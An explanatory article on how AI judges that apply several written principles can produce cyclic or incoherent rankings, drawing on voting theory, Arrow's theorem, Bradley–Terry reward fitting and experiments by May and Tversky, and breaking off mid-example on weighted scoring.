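# Do AI judges that apply written principles give consistent rankings?

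## What does a judge that follows written principles produce, and when is its ranking coherent?

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores language models' responses. Developers use judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and many give the judge a written principle to apply, such as "choose the more honest response". Most also want responses that are helpful and harmless, so they end up with several verdicts on the same responses and have to combine them into one ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 1780s that even when each voter has a consistent ranking, a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Economists and decision analysts have since studied the same problem in choices that involve several criteria.

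### From a prompt to a verdict

To produce AI feedback, a developer collects prompts, the questions or requests that users typically send, and has a model write two or more responses to each. The judge then receives a prompt, two of the responses and a principle, and replies with the label of the response that fits the principle better. Thousands of these pairwise verdicts make up a dataset.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a training method on this procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote 16 principles for choosing the more harmless response, and the judge applied one of them, drawn at random, to each comparison. Human raters still supplied the verdicts on helpfulness. The judge's verdicts helped train a preference model, more commonly called a reward model, which gives any response a score. Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to produce responses with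 high scores. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses.

Some developers show the judge more than one principle at a time. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a whole set of principles and asked which of two responses conformed better to the set. The answer formed part of the reward in training, and a different judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared responses in the same way to evaluate the finished models. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a judge that reads two responses together but scores each one separately on every criterion. It gives 0 or 10 for hard rules such as factual accuracy, and anything from 0 to 10 for softer qualities such as coherence. The system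 submits every pair in both orders and averages the scores, because language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt.

It is hard to say how far to trust a single verdict, because there is no answer key for "more honest". Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check their judge. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others in 52.2 to 73.0% of cases, and the judge agreed with the human majority in 73.0 to 78.9%. The judge therefore matched people at least as well as people matched one another, though disagreement was still common. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable judges may interpret the same principle differently.

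### One principle at a time

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines a principle-specific preference between two responses, A and B. It is +1 if A adheres better to the principle, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither clearly does or the principle has no bearing on the pair. Buyl and colleagues expect such verdicts to leave less to the judge's discretion than asking generally which response is "safer", since it is easier to see which one gives more help with a crime.

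A list of principles puts every pair of responses into exactly one of three cases. The pair is in consensus if at least one principle favors one response and none favors the other. It is in conflict if at least one principle favors the first response (+1) and at least one favors the second (−1). It is in indifference if every principle is neutral (0). For example, if the principles are "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "refer to experts", there is a consensus for "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". There is a conflict between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", because "be helpful" favors the aspirin and "refer to experts" favors the doctor.

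To find out how common these cases are, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI behaviour, among them "be helpful", "avoid harm", "be obedient" and "protect free speech". They applied them to two safety-training datasets of response pairs: 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each pair by each principle, with the responses presented in both orders. The team discarded the cases in which the order changed the result, 0.7% in the Anthropic data and 3% in the other set. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

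These shares reflect how GPT-4o interprets the 21 principles, and another judge might produce more or less conflict. Just one opposed pair among the 210 possible pairs of principles is enough to count as conflict, so 15–20% is a modest figure. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles may reduce indifference but will probably increase both conflict and consensus.

When the principles conflict, or none of them favours either response, the list does not settle the verdict. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a further judgment must then enter somewhere, whether in the instructions to annotators, in a tie-breaking rule or in the procedure for aggregation. Whatever then decides the verdict is called a combining rule. It may be a majority vote among the principles, a weighted sum of scores, a fixed order of priority, or just the judge's overall impression.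 Even when the principles agreed, the human annotators of both datasets quite often chose the response that no principle favoured.

### Rankings, ties and strengths

A ranking can be incoherent only if it covers at least three responses, so a conflict between principles over one pair alone doesn't make it incoherent. Verdicts are transitive if, whenever the judge picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. If it picks C over A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no order from best to worst fits all three.

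If a judge may declare ties, its ranking must allow responses to share a place. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, state the standard result. If a judge can compare every pair, counting a tie as a valid result, and its comparisons are transitive, one can assign each response a number so that the order of the numbers matches every comparison. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treat such a ranking as the mark of a rational judge.

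If a judge's verdicts include no ties, a tester can check them for cycles by looking only at groups of three responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without ties, any set of responses with a cycle also contains a cycle of three. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it picks C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it picks A over C, then A, C and D do. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, one response at a time. With six responses, a tester needs 15 pairwise verdicts and has 20 triples to inspect.

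Ties can also produce contradictions. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates circular chains from cases in which the judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C. No ranking with ties can reproduce that pattern, but the judge's underlying scores may still be consistent. Suppose a judge scores three responses 5, 6 and 7 and declares a tie whenever the gap is no more than 1. It will tie the 5 with the 6 and the 6 with the 7, but put the 7 above the 5. The coding used by Buyl and colleagues adds another complication, because a 0 can mean either that two responses are equally honest or that honesty is not relevant to comparing them. If A and B are equally honest, and so are B and C, then A and C should be too, but the same inference need not hold when 0 means that honesty is irrelevant.

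When the judge also states how much better one response is than another, coherence requires more than transitivity. If A is twice as good as B, and B is three times as good as C, then A must be six times as good as C. A judge that says A is only one and a half times as good as C still ranks the responses A, B, C without a cycle, but no set of scores fits all three of its statements. If a set of scores does fit all of a judge's statements, its ranking must be transitive.

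The same demand is built into the Bradley–Terry model, which most developers use to turn pairwise verdicts into scores. If A has score a and B has score b, the model gives

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, a − b. The odds are exp(a − b), so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose the judge picks A over B two times in three (odds of 2 to 1) and B over C three times in four (odds of 3 to 1). The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or about 86%. If the judge picks A over C only 60% of the time, its preferences are still transitive, but they don't fit the model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this gap between the predicted and observed rates to measure what they call soft non-transitivity,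 and reserve "hard" for verdicts that break transitivity outright.

### Where a contradiction can arise

A cycle in the final verdicts may come from any of three layers, and the final verdicts alone do not reveal which.

The inconsistency may arise within a single principle. For example, a judge asked only about honesty might pick A over B, B over C and C over A. The rule for combining principles doesn't cause this cycle, because the judge is applying only one principle.

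A cycle may also come from how the principles are combined, even if the judge is perfectly consistent on each one. *Constitutional AI* draws a principle at random for each comparison. Suppose the judge finds A more honest than B, B more harmless than C, and C more helpful than A. All three verdicts may be correct, and the judge cannot have contradicted itself on any principle because it used each only once. The dataset still contains a cycle. Applying every principle to every comparison and taking a majority vote can also produce one.

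The remaining possibility is that the judge does not rank the principles consistently. It might put honesty above harmlessness, harmlessness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, a model must choose among military targets of equal value that differ only in the moral principle the collateral damage would violate. Striking target A would make civilians witness deaths, B would damage an ally's tanks, and C would destroy a significant religious site. If the model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it is not choosing by how serious the violation is, even if it justifies each choice well.

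If a judge's verdicts on a single principle, such as honesty, form a cycle, a developer has reason to doubt the judge, or at least its prompt. If each principle gives a consistent ranking and only the combined verdicts form a cycle, a judge that assesses honesty better would not help. If the priorities among the principles form a cycle, someone has to decide how to rank the principles.

### What a cycle does in practice

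The training methods described above need a reward, which is one number per response. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving exact ties aside, scores that agree with every pairwise preference exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, then A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. They study majorities of human raters, but the result depends only on the pattern of pairwise preferences, so it also holds for an AI judge. The result is strong because the scores only have to get the order right, whatever the size of the gaps between them.

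Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give a numerical example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the winner's score in each pair would have to exceed the loser's by the logarithm of the odds, log 2. If the scores are a, b and c, the differences (a − b), (b − c) and (c − a) would then add up to 3 log 2, but they always add up to zero, so no scores fit these probabilities.

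The fitting procedure still returns scores. In this example, the preferences are symmetrical, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The judge had a two-to-one preference in each comparison, but the scores don't show this. A developer who looks only at the scores would conclude that the judge found the responses equally good.

Cycles also make the winner depend on which comparisons someone runs. For example, if the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the winner of a knockout depends on which pair meets first. If A meets B first, A advances and loses to C. If B meets C first, B advances and loses to A. If C meets A first, C advances and loses to B.

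A similar problem arises when evaluators compare every model against one fixed opponent, as the benchmark AlpacaEval does. With A as the opponent in the same circle, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B when it compares the two directly. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and found that the ranking changed with the choice of opponent. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders of presentation, they found no outright cycles, but the strengths of the judge's preferences were still incoherent enough to change the ranking.

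Some cycles are harmless. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them. A developer who wants only the best response can take the fourth and ignore the cycle. The cycle is harder to ignore in training, where all four responses need a reward score.

### A coherent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer response gives transitive verdicts, with no cycles, and character counts would even give those verdicts coherent strengths. But it is useless for judging honesty. Wasson and colleagues similarly point out that a model's moral choices may fit a ranking even when the process that produced them had no moral content. Transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of weighing they have in mind.

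Testing for coherence is attractive because it requires no correct answers. Feng and colleagues argue that human labels are an unreliable standard anyway, citing annotator agreement of only 66% and 63% in two well-known datasets. Across thirteen models, their consistency measures correlated closely with performance on two benchmarks with reference labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Coherence and accuracy therefore tend to go together among ordinary judges, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the judge that counts characters would pass every test of transitivity.

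## Can principles that are each consistent combine into a cycle?

Principles that are each consistent can combine into a cycle, even with only three principles and three responses. Suppose a user asks how to treat back pain at home. Response A is a detailed exercise plan that promises relief within a week. Response B accurately describes strong painkillers and their doses. Response C advises the user to see a doctor and somewhat exaggerates the danger of waiting. A judge might reasonably rank them as follows:

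| Principle | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Honesty | B | C | A |
| Harmlessness | C | A | B |

Each row is a complete, consistent ranking. Helpfulness and harmlessness rank A above B, helpfulness and honesty rank B above C, and honesty and harmlessness rank C above A. If each principle gets one vote on every pair, each pair is decided two to one, and the three results form a cycle.

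This is Condorcet's paradox with principles in place of voters. A different pair of principles makes up the majority for each verdict, so the three verdicts need not be consistent with one another. Each principle supports only two of the three.

The votes don't have to be equal. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the same three rankings for preference training, with groups of annotators where the table has principles. If the groups make up shares α₁, α₂ and α₃ of the population, A beats B with a share of 1 − α₂, because only the second group prefers B. In the same way, B beats C with 1 − α₃ and C beats A with 1 − α₁. The cycle therefore appears whenever no group makes up half the population or more. A developer who gives helpfulness 45% of the votes, honesty 30% and harmlessness 25% still gets it. (Weighted sums of scores behave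 differently, because they take account of how large each gap is.)

Drawing one principle at random for each comparison, as *Constitutional AI* does, also produces a cycle. If the three principles are equally likely, each verdict in the cycle comes up two-thirds of the time, as in the example from Dong and colleagues that no set of scores can fit. The trained scores then depend on which pairs the developer sampled. If only the comparison of A with C is missing, the fitted scores put A first, but if only the comparison of A with B is missing, they put B first.

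### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that one person who weighs several criteria could produce the same cycle as a group of voters. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how he tested this on 62 college students, who chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. This is the same pattern as in the table above. May showed the students only two partners at a time, at different times, and did not let them declare a tie.

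Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. According to May, they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three attributes.

Guessing is unlikely to explain May's cycles, although some later authors attributed the result to the ban on ties, which forced students with no preference to pick someone. Three coin flips, one for each pair, form a cycle a quarter of the time, but guesses would produce cycles in both directions about equally often. All 17 of May's cycles ran in the direction that the majority rule predicts, and the chance of that with fair guesses is 1 in 131,072.

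It is harder to exclude the possibility that students picked one attribute at random for each comparison and let it decide. Each student would then produce the predicted cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, or 4%. Among 62 students, that makes about 18 predicted cycles and two reverse cycles, close to the 17 and none that May observed. We therefore can't tell from the number of cycles whether the students added up attributes or switched between them. Similarly, an AI judge could produce the cycle either by taking a majority vote of its principles or by drawing one at random for each comparison.

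May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations a theory that gives each option a number cannot capture people's preferences "even to an approximation". His experiment is weak support for so broad a claim, because it used one triple of partners, designed to produce a cycle, and 45 of the 62 students still ranked them consistently. It is better evidence that criteria can combine into a cycle than that they usually do. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, by Wang, He and He, also studied the choice of partners, using repeated comparisons, and found that all four models that require transitive preferences accounted for the choices better than the four that allow intransitive ones.

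### How likely a cycle is

Three responses can be ranked in six orders, so three principles can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The majority results form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A only when the principles give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways. The rankings ACB, CBA and BAC produce the opposite cycle, also in six ways. If all rankings are equally likely and the principles are independent, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 1 in 18 (5.6%).

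More principles raise the figure, though not by much. It reaches 8.7% with 101 random rankings and levels off at about 8.8%. The exact limit is

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

The 1/4 is what the chance of a cycle would be if a coin flip decided each pair. The other term arises because each individual ranking is consistent. A ranking can contain at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so each verdict makes the others less likely (their correlation is −1/3), and some of this negative correlation remains in the results of the vote.

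Adding responses matters more. Six responses contain 20 triples, so three random rankings will produce 20/18, or slightly more than one, cyclic triple on average. More responses also make it less likely that one will beat all the others. In simulations with 25 random rankings, no option did so in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Dong and colleagues found a related effect inside reward models. A model that represents responses more finely distinguishes more of them, which exposes more cycles that no score can fit.

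Random rankings are close to a worst case, because real principles usually have something in common. A response full of errors will do badly on honesty and also on helpfulness. To see how much this helps, suppose that each of three principles has a probability q of adopting one shared ranking, say of general quality, and otherwise ranks at random. If two principles share a ranking they outvote the third on every pair, and there is no cycle. The chance of a cycle falls to

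(1/18) × (1 − q)² × (1 + 2q).

With q = 1/2 it is 1 in 36, half the original figure. With q = 0.8 it is about 0.6%.

Direct opposition between two principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, also doesn't cause cycles. If harmlessness exactly reverses the helpfulness ranking, the two cancel out on every pair, and honesty decides the overall ranking. A cycle occurs when the three principles give rankings that are each shifted by one place from the last.

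If every principle ranks all three responses, a cycle also requires the principles to conflict on all three pairs. Suppose that at least one principle puts A over B and none puts B over A. Any principle that puts B over C must then also put A over C, so a majority for B over C means a majority for A over C, which rules out a cycle. Buyl and colleagues found conflicts in only 15–20% of pairs, which suggests that triples with three conflicts are uncommon, although principles that conflict on one pair of responses to a prompt may well conflict on the others too.

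Elections also produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. Of 883 three-candidate contests taken from real ranked ballots, 0.7% had a cycle. But those contests had hundreds of voters, and a list of principles is like an electorate with very few voters, where one vote can reverse a majority. On one online voting service, cycles appeared in 17% of elections with at least ten votes and in 1.2% of those with at least 300. These models only indicate what to expect, so how often AI judges produce cycles has to be measured.

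### What the final verdicts can hide

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority votes among consistent rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise verdicts. To make A beat B, he adds two voters. The first ranks A first, B second and the other options below them in some order. The second ranks the other options first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. The two voters agree that A beats B and cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair makes the majorities match the chosen pattern.

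The recipe uses two rankings for every pair of responses, so it uses 30 for a set of six. If the list of principles is long enough and a developer sees only the combined verdicts, cycles in those verdicts, however many, do not prove that the judge contradicted itself on any principle. To find out whether it did, the developer needs the judge's preferences under each principle.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

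Majority voting is one combining rule among many, and it is natural to look for a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the search cannot fully succeed. Suppose that a rule takes a complete ranking from each principle on a finite list and returns one transitive ranking, ties allowed, of three or more responses. Arrow's conditions, restated for principles, are these:

- The rule returns a ranking whatever the principles' rankings are.
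- If every principle puts A over B, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how each principle orders A and B, and no third response affects it.
- No principle is a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always prevail whatever the others favour.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but sometimes produces a cycle. A strict priority order makes its first principle a dictator. The Borda count, which gives a response points for its place in each ranking, breaks the third condition. With two points for first place and one for second, A, B and C in the opening table tie at three points each. If C is removed and the points are recounted, A beats B by two points to one, even though each principle still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

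An AI judge that sees only two responses at a time automatically satisfies the third condition, because no other response can affect its verdict. If such a judge applies a fixed rule to the principles' orderings, respects unanimity and never produces a cycle whatever those orderings are, then one of its principles must be a dictator.

Evaluators of AI models have already applied voting theory to criteria instead of voters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the competing models, and estimates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 datasets and 4,507 models, the median was 12 datasets under pairwise majority and 22 under mean win rate, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties. Mean win rate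 breaks Arrow's third condition, but may still be worth using because it is harder to rig.

How much the theorem should worry a developer depends on whether its conditions suit principles. A dictator is unfair to other voters, but principles don't need to be treated equally, and a developer may be content for "do not help with a serious crime" to override everything else. The first condition may also be too strong, since some combinations of rankings may never occur in practice. Finally, the theorem covers only rules that use the order of the responses. A developer whose judge gives comparable scores can add them up instead.

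### When majorities cannot cycle

An odd number of principles cannot produce a majority cycle if the responses can be arranged on a line so that each principle ranks them lower the further they lie from its top-ranked response on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's top choice then beats every other option.

Suppose three responses to a risky question differ only in caution: a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Helpfulness ranks the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. Harmlessness reverses that order, and proportionality ranks the partial answer first. The partial answer therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one, so there is no cycle, however proportionality ranks the other two.

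If the principles are single-peaked over three responses, the response in the middle of the line is not the worst under any principle. In the opening table, each response is the worst under one principle, so no ordering of the responses makes the principles single-peaked. The back-pain answers differ in how much they exaggerate, how much practical help they give and how dangerous their advice is, and no single scale captures all three differences. Responses from different models probably differ in more ways than versions of one response written to be more or less cautious. If so, cycles are more likely when a judge compares models than when it compares such versions.

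With only two principles, a strict majority requires both to agree, so their votes cannot form a cycle. They can still leave ties that fit no ranking. In the table, the helpfulness and honesty rows both put B over C, but they disagree about A and B and about A and C. So A ties with B and with C, while B beats C.

### Priority orders and "about equal"

A judge can apply principles in strict priority order, starting with the most important and turning to the next only if the two responses tie exactly. If each principle gives a complete ranking, the result is always transitive, so no cycle can form. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, and consider the highest principle that separates any of the three responses. All three tie on every principle above it, so on this one A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. At least one of these comparisons is not a tie, so A is better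 than C on this principle and therefore beats C overall.

Exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so the lower-ranked principles would hardly ever count. A developer may therefore tell the judge to put harmlessness first and consider helpfulness if two responses are about equally harmless. Allowing approximate ties is enough to bring cycles back. For example, the judge might decide on harmlessness when harm scores differ by at least two points, and on helpfulness when they differ by less.

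| Response | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

A and B are one point apart in harm, so helpfulness decides and B wins. B and C are also one point apart in harm, so C wins on helpfulness. A and C are two points apart, so harm decides and A wins. The judge has picked B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a cycle, even though there were only two principles, both were scored without error, and there was no majority vote.

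Each step adds a little harm that the rule doesn't count, and the harm adds up. A developer who repeatedly revises a response and keeps every revision the judge prefers would move from A to B to C, ending with a response that the judge ranks below the original.

The cycle comes from measuring "about equal" by the gap between two responses. Sorting harm scores into fixed bands avoids it. If scores of 0 and 1 both count as acceptable and 2 does not, A and B tie on harm and both beat C. Helpfulness then puts B over A, so the ranking is B, A, C. The drawback is that the edge of the band is somewhat arbitrary, since a one-point difference in harm counts between B and C but not between A and B. The pass-or-fail rules in *Focal Reward* are bands of this kind.

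A verdict of "does not apply" can have the same effect as a threshold. The judge may find harmlessness irrelevant between A and B and between B and C, because the differences look too slight to matter, but relevant between A and C. A priority rule then decides the first two pairs by helpfulness, which produces the same cycle. The harmlessness verdicts contain no cycle, so a tester who looks only for cycles within each principle will miss the problem. The tester also has to check for cases where a principle gives no preference between A and B or between B and C, but does give one between A and C.

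When some principles don't apply to every pair of responses, majority voting can produce a cycle even if no principles disagree. Suppose honesty applies only to responses A and B and favours A, harmlessness applies only to B and C and favours B, and helpfulness applies only to C and A and favours C. Every pair is in consensus under Buyl and colleagues' definition, because no principle opposes the verdict, but the three verdicts form a cycle. The argument that a cycle needs a conflict on every pair holds only when each principle ranks all three responses.

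### Tversky's experiments

Thresholds are a sensible response to noisy scores, which is partly why the psychologist Amos Tversky thought people would use them. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' intelligence scores differ by three points or less, the employer hires the more experienced one. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because it takes the criteria in order, as a dictionary takes letters, and a semiorder because it ignores small differences on a criterion.

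Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as a black sector on a disc, so that a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability.

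Tversky screened 18 Harvard students for signs of this pattern, kept eight, and had each of them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had circular preferences, where preferring a gamble means choosing it more than half the time. Tversky counted the violations as statistically significant for five of them. One participant described the threshold rule almost exactly but, when Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

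Of 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern on the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, which made them harder to overlook. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated each selected student's threshold and built a set of applicants around it. Of the resulting triples, 31% were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences with some random variation.

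Tversky also proved a theorem that explains why so many reasonable rules go wrong. Suppose that a person compares two options one criterion at a time, converts the gap on each criterion into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. In symbols, x beats y if

φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0,

where x₁ is the value of x on the first criterion and each φ is a continuous, increasing function that treats gains and losses symmetrically. With three or more criteria, the verdicts are sure to be transitive only if every φ is a straight line, so that a gap twice as large always counts for exactly twice as much. In that case the rule amounts to giving each option a total score. With two criteria there is slightly more room, because both may use the same curve up to a change of units.

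The opening table shows how narrow this exception is. If each response gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A is ahead of B by 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and behind by 2 on honesty. When gaps count in proportion to their size, these sum to zero. The same holds for the other pairs, so all three responses tie. If the judge squares the gaps, so that large ones count for more, A gains 1 + 1 and loses 4, so B wins. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C. Majority voting, which ignores the size of the gaps, gave the same cycle in the opposite direction. A judge that gives extra weight to large gaps and one that only counts principles can therefore both produce a cycle from the same scores.

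### How common are such cycles in people?

Psychologists cited Tversky's paper for decades as proof that people have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the proof fails, partly for statistical reasons. Tversky used a standard test that does not work when the hypothesis specifies only whether a probability is above or below one half, as it did here. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with a suitable test and found only one significant violation.

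The other part goes back to Condorcet. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and her rankings by distance on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Her choices look circular, although she follows a consistent ranking each day. Tversky's participants might likewise have had a consistent ranking at each moment but changed it between moments.

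Shifting rankings cannot explain everything, and that makes the idea testable. Whenever a ranking puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C. The probabilities must therefore satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and they pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If they pick A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain their choices.

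By this standard, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from a mixture of consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened people on the same gambles, updated to 2007 prices, and on two further sets. One person violated the inequalities significantly, on two of the three sets. Of 107 data sets pooled across participants, from studies including May's, four showed significant violations, about as many as expected by chance. The test had some ability to detect violations, since in simulations it rejected 77% of a thousand randomly chosen alternatives.

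These results show that transitive rankings can account for most of the data, but not that people never use thresholds. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, provoked genuine cycles with sets of lotteries in which the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on transitive preferences with random variation. People seem to choose in cycles rarely, and mostly when someone has designed the options to produce them.

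The dispute matters less for AI judges than it may seem. Whether people use a threshold rule is an empirical question, but a judge that faithfully follows one will produce the cycle in the harm example every time. The professor's defence, that each choice came from a consistent ranking, does not help a developer who has to fit one set of scores to all the choices.

If a developer draws principles at random and each gives a fixed, complete ranking, the judge's choice frequencies must satisfy the inequality, whatever the mix of principles. The two-in-three cycle from the opening table satisfies it exactly at the limit: 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Frequencies that clearly violate the inequality must come from something other than mixing such rankings, such as a contradiction within a principle or a "does not apply" that changes from pair to pair.

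## Does weighting the principles remove the problem?

Giving each principle a weight and adding up the scores does get rid of cycles. Suppose response x scores vⱼ(x) on principle j, which has weight wⱼ. Its total is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

and the response with the higher total wins. If A beats B and B beats C, then V(A) > V(B) and V(B) > V(C). So V(A) > V(C), and A beats C.

The proof holds for any weights and scores, as long as each response keeps the same scores whichever response it is compared with. A judge that scores two responses side by side, like the one in *Focal Reward*, may not meet this condition. It could give A a total of 7 and B 6, then B 7 and C 6, then C 7 and A 6, so A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. Scoring each response once, on its own, avoids this cycle.

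Weighting the principles can leave a cycle in place if the weights apply to votes on each pair of answers, but not if they apply to scores that are added up. In the back-pain example, the rankings are ABC for helpfulness, BCA for honesty and CAB for harmlessness. If their votes are weighted 45%, 30% and 25%, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so the cycle remains. If each answer instead scores 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, the weighted totals are 1.15 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.80 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C.

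The vote and the sum rank A and C differently. C leads by one point each on honesty and harmlessness, which together hold 55% of the weight, while A leads by two points on helpfulness. The vote does not account for the size of these leads.

### Adding log-odds and averaging probabilities

A judge that compares the same pair many times may not always pick the same response, so each principle gives a probability that A beats B. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model fits each principle. The log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of the odds) are then sⱼ(A) − sⱼ(B), where sⱼ is the score under principle j. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

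w₁[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] + … + wₙ[sₙ(A) − sₙ(B)] = S(A) − S(B),

where S(x) = w₁s₁(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x). The right-hand side is again a difference between two scores, so the combined log-odds also follow a Bradley–Terry model, and no cycle can occur. A developer who trains one reward model per principle on pairwise verdicts and adds up the rewards is doing this.

Drawing a principle at random for each comparison, as in *Constitutional AI*, averages the probabilities instead, which is how the three rankings above gave a two-in-three cycle. That cycle survives when the principles are less certain of their rankings. Suppose that under each principle neighbouring responses are g apart in score, so that the best and worst are 2g apart. A is then ahead of B by g on helpfulness and harmlessness, and behind by 2g on honesty. With equal weights these log-odds cancel out, and the combined model predicts 50% for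 every pair. The averages come out differently:

| Gap g | Each verdict in the cycle, averaging probabilities | The same verdict, adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 50% |

The averages exceed 50% for every positive g because probabilities level off as they approach 0 or 1, so a deficit of 2g lowers A's average less than its two leads of g together raise it. This is a case of Tversky's theorem, because the gaps no longer count in proportion to their size. The cycle is also hard to detect when the gaps are small. If the average is 53%, a tester would need well over a thousand verdicts on each pair to distinguish it from a coin flip.

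A drawback of log-odds is that they measure how sure the judge is, not how much the difference matters. If the judge is 99% sure that A is slightly more polite and 70% sure that B is much more honest, the log-odds are 4.6 in favour of A and 0.85 in favour of B. Honesty would need more than five times the weight of politeness for B to win.

### What a point is worth

A developer who uses a weighted sum assumes that a point on one principle can be exchanged for a fixed number of points on another. Suppose a judge scores two responses for helpfulness and honesty from 0 to 10, and the developer weights both principles equally. Someone then reports honesty from 0 to 100 instead.

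| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty (0–10) | Total | Honesty (0–100) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 14 | 50 | 59 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 13 | 70 | 76 |

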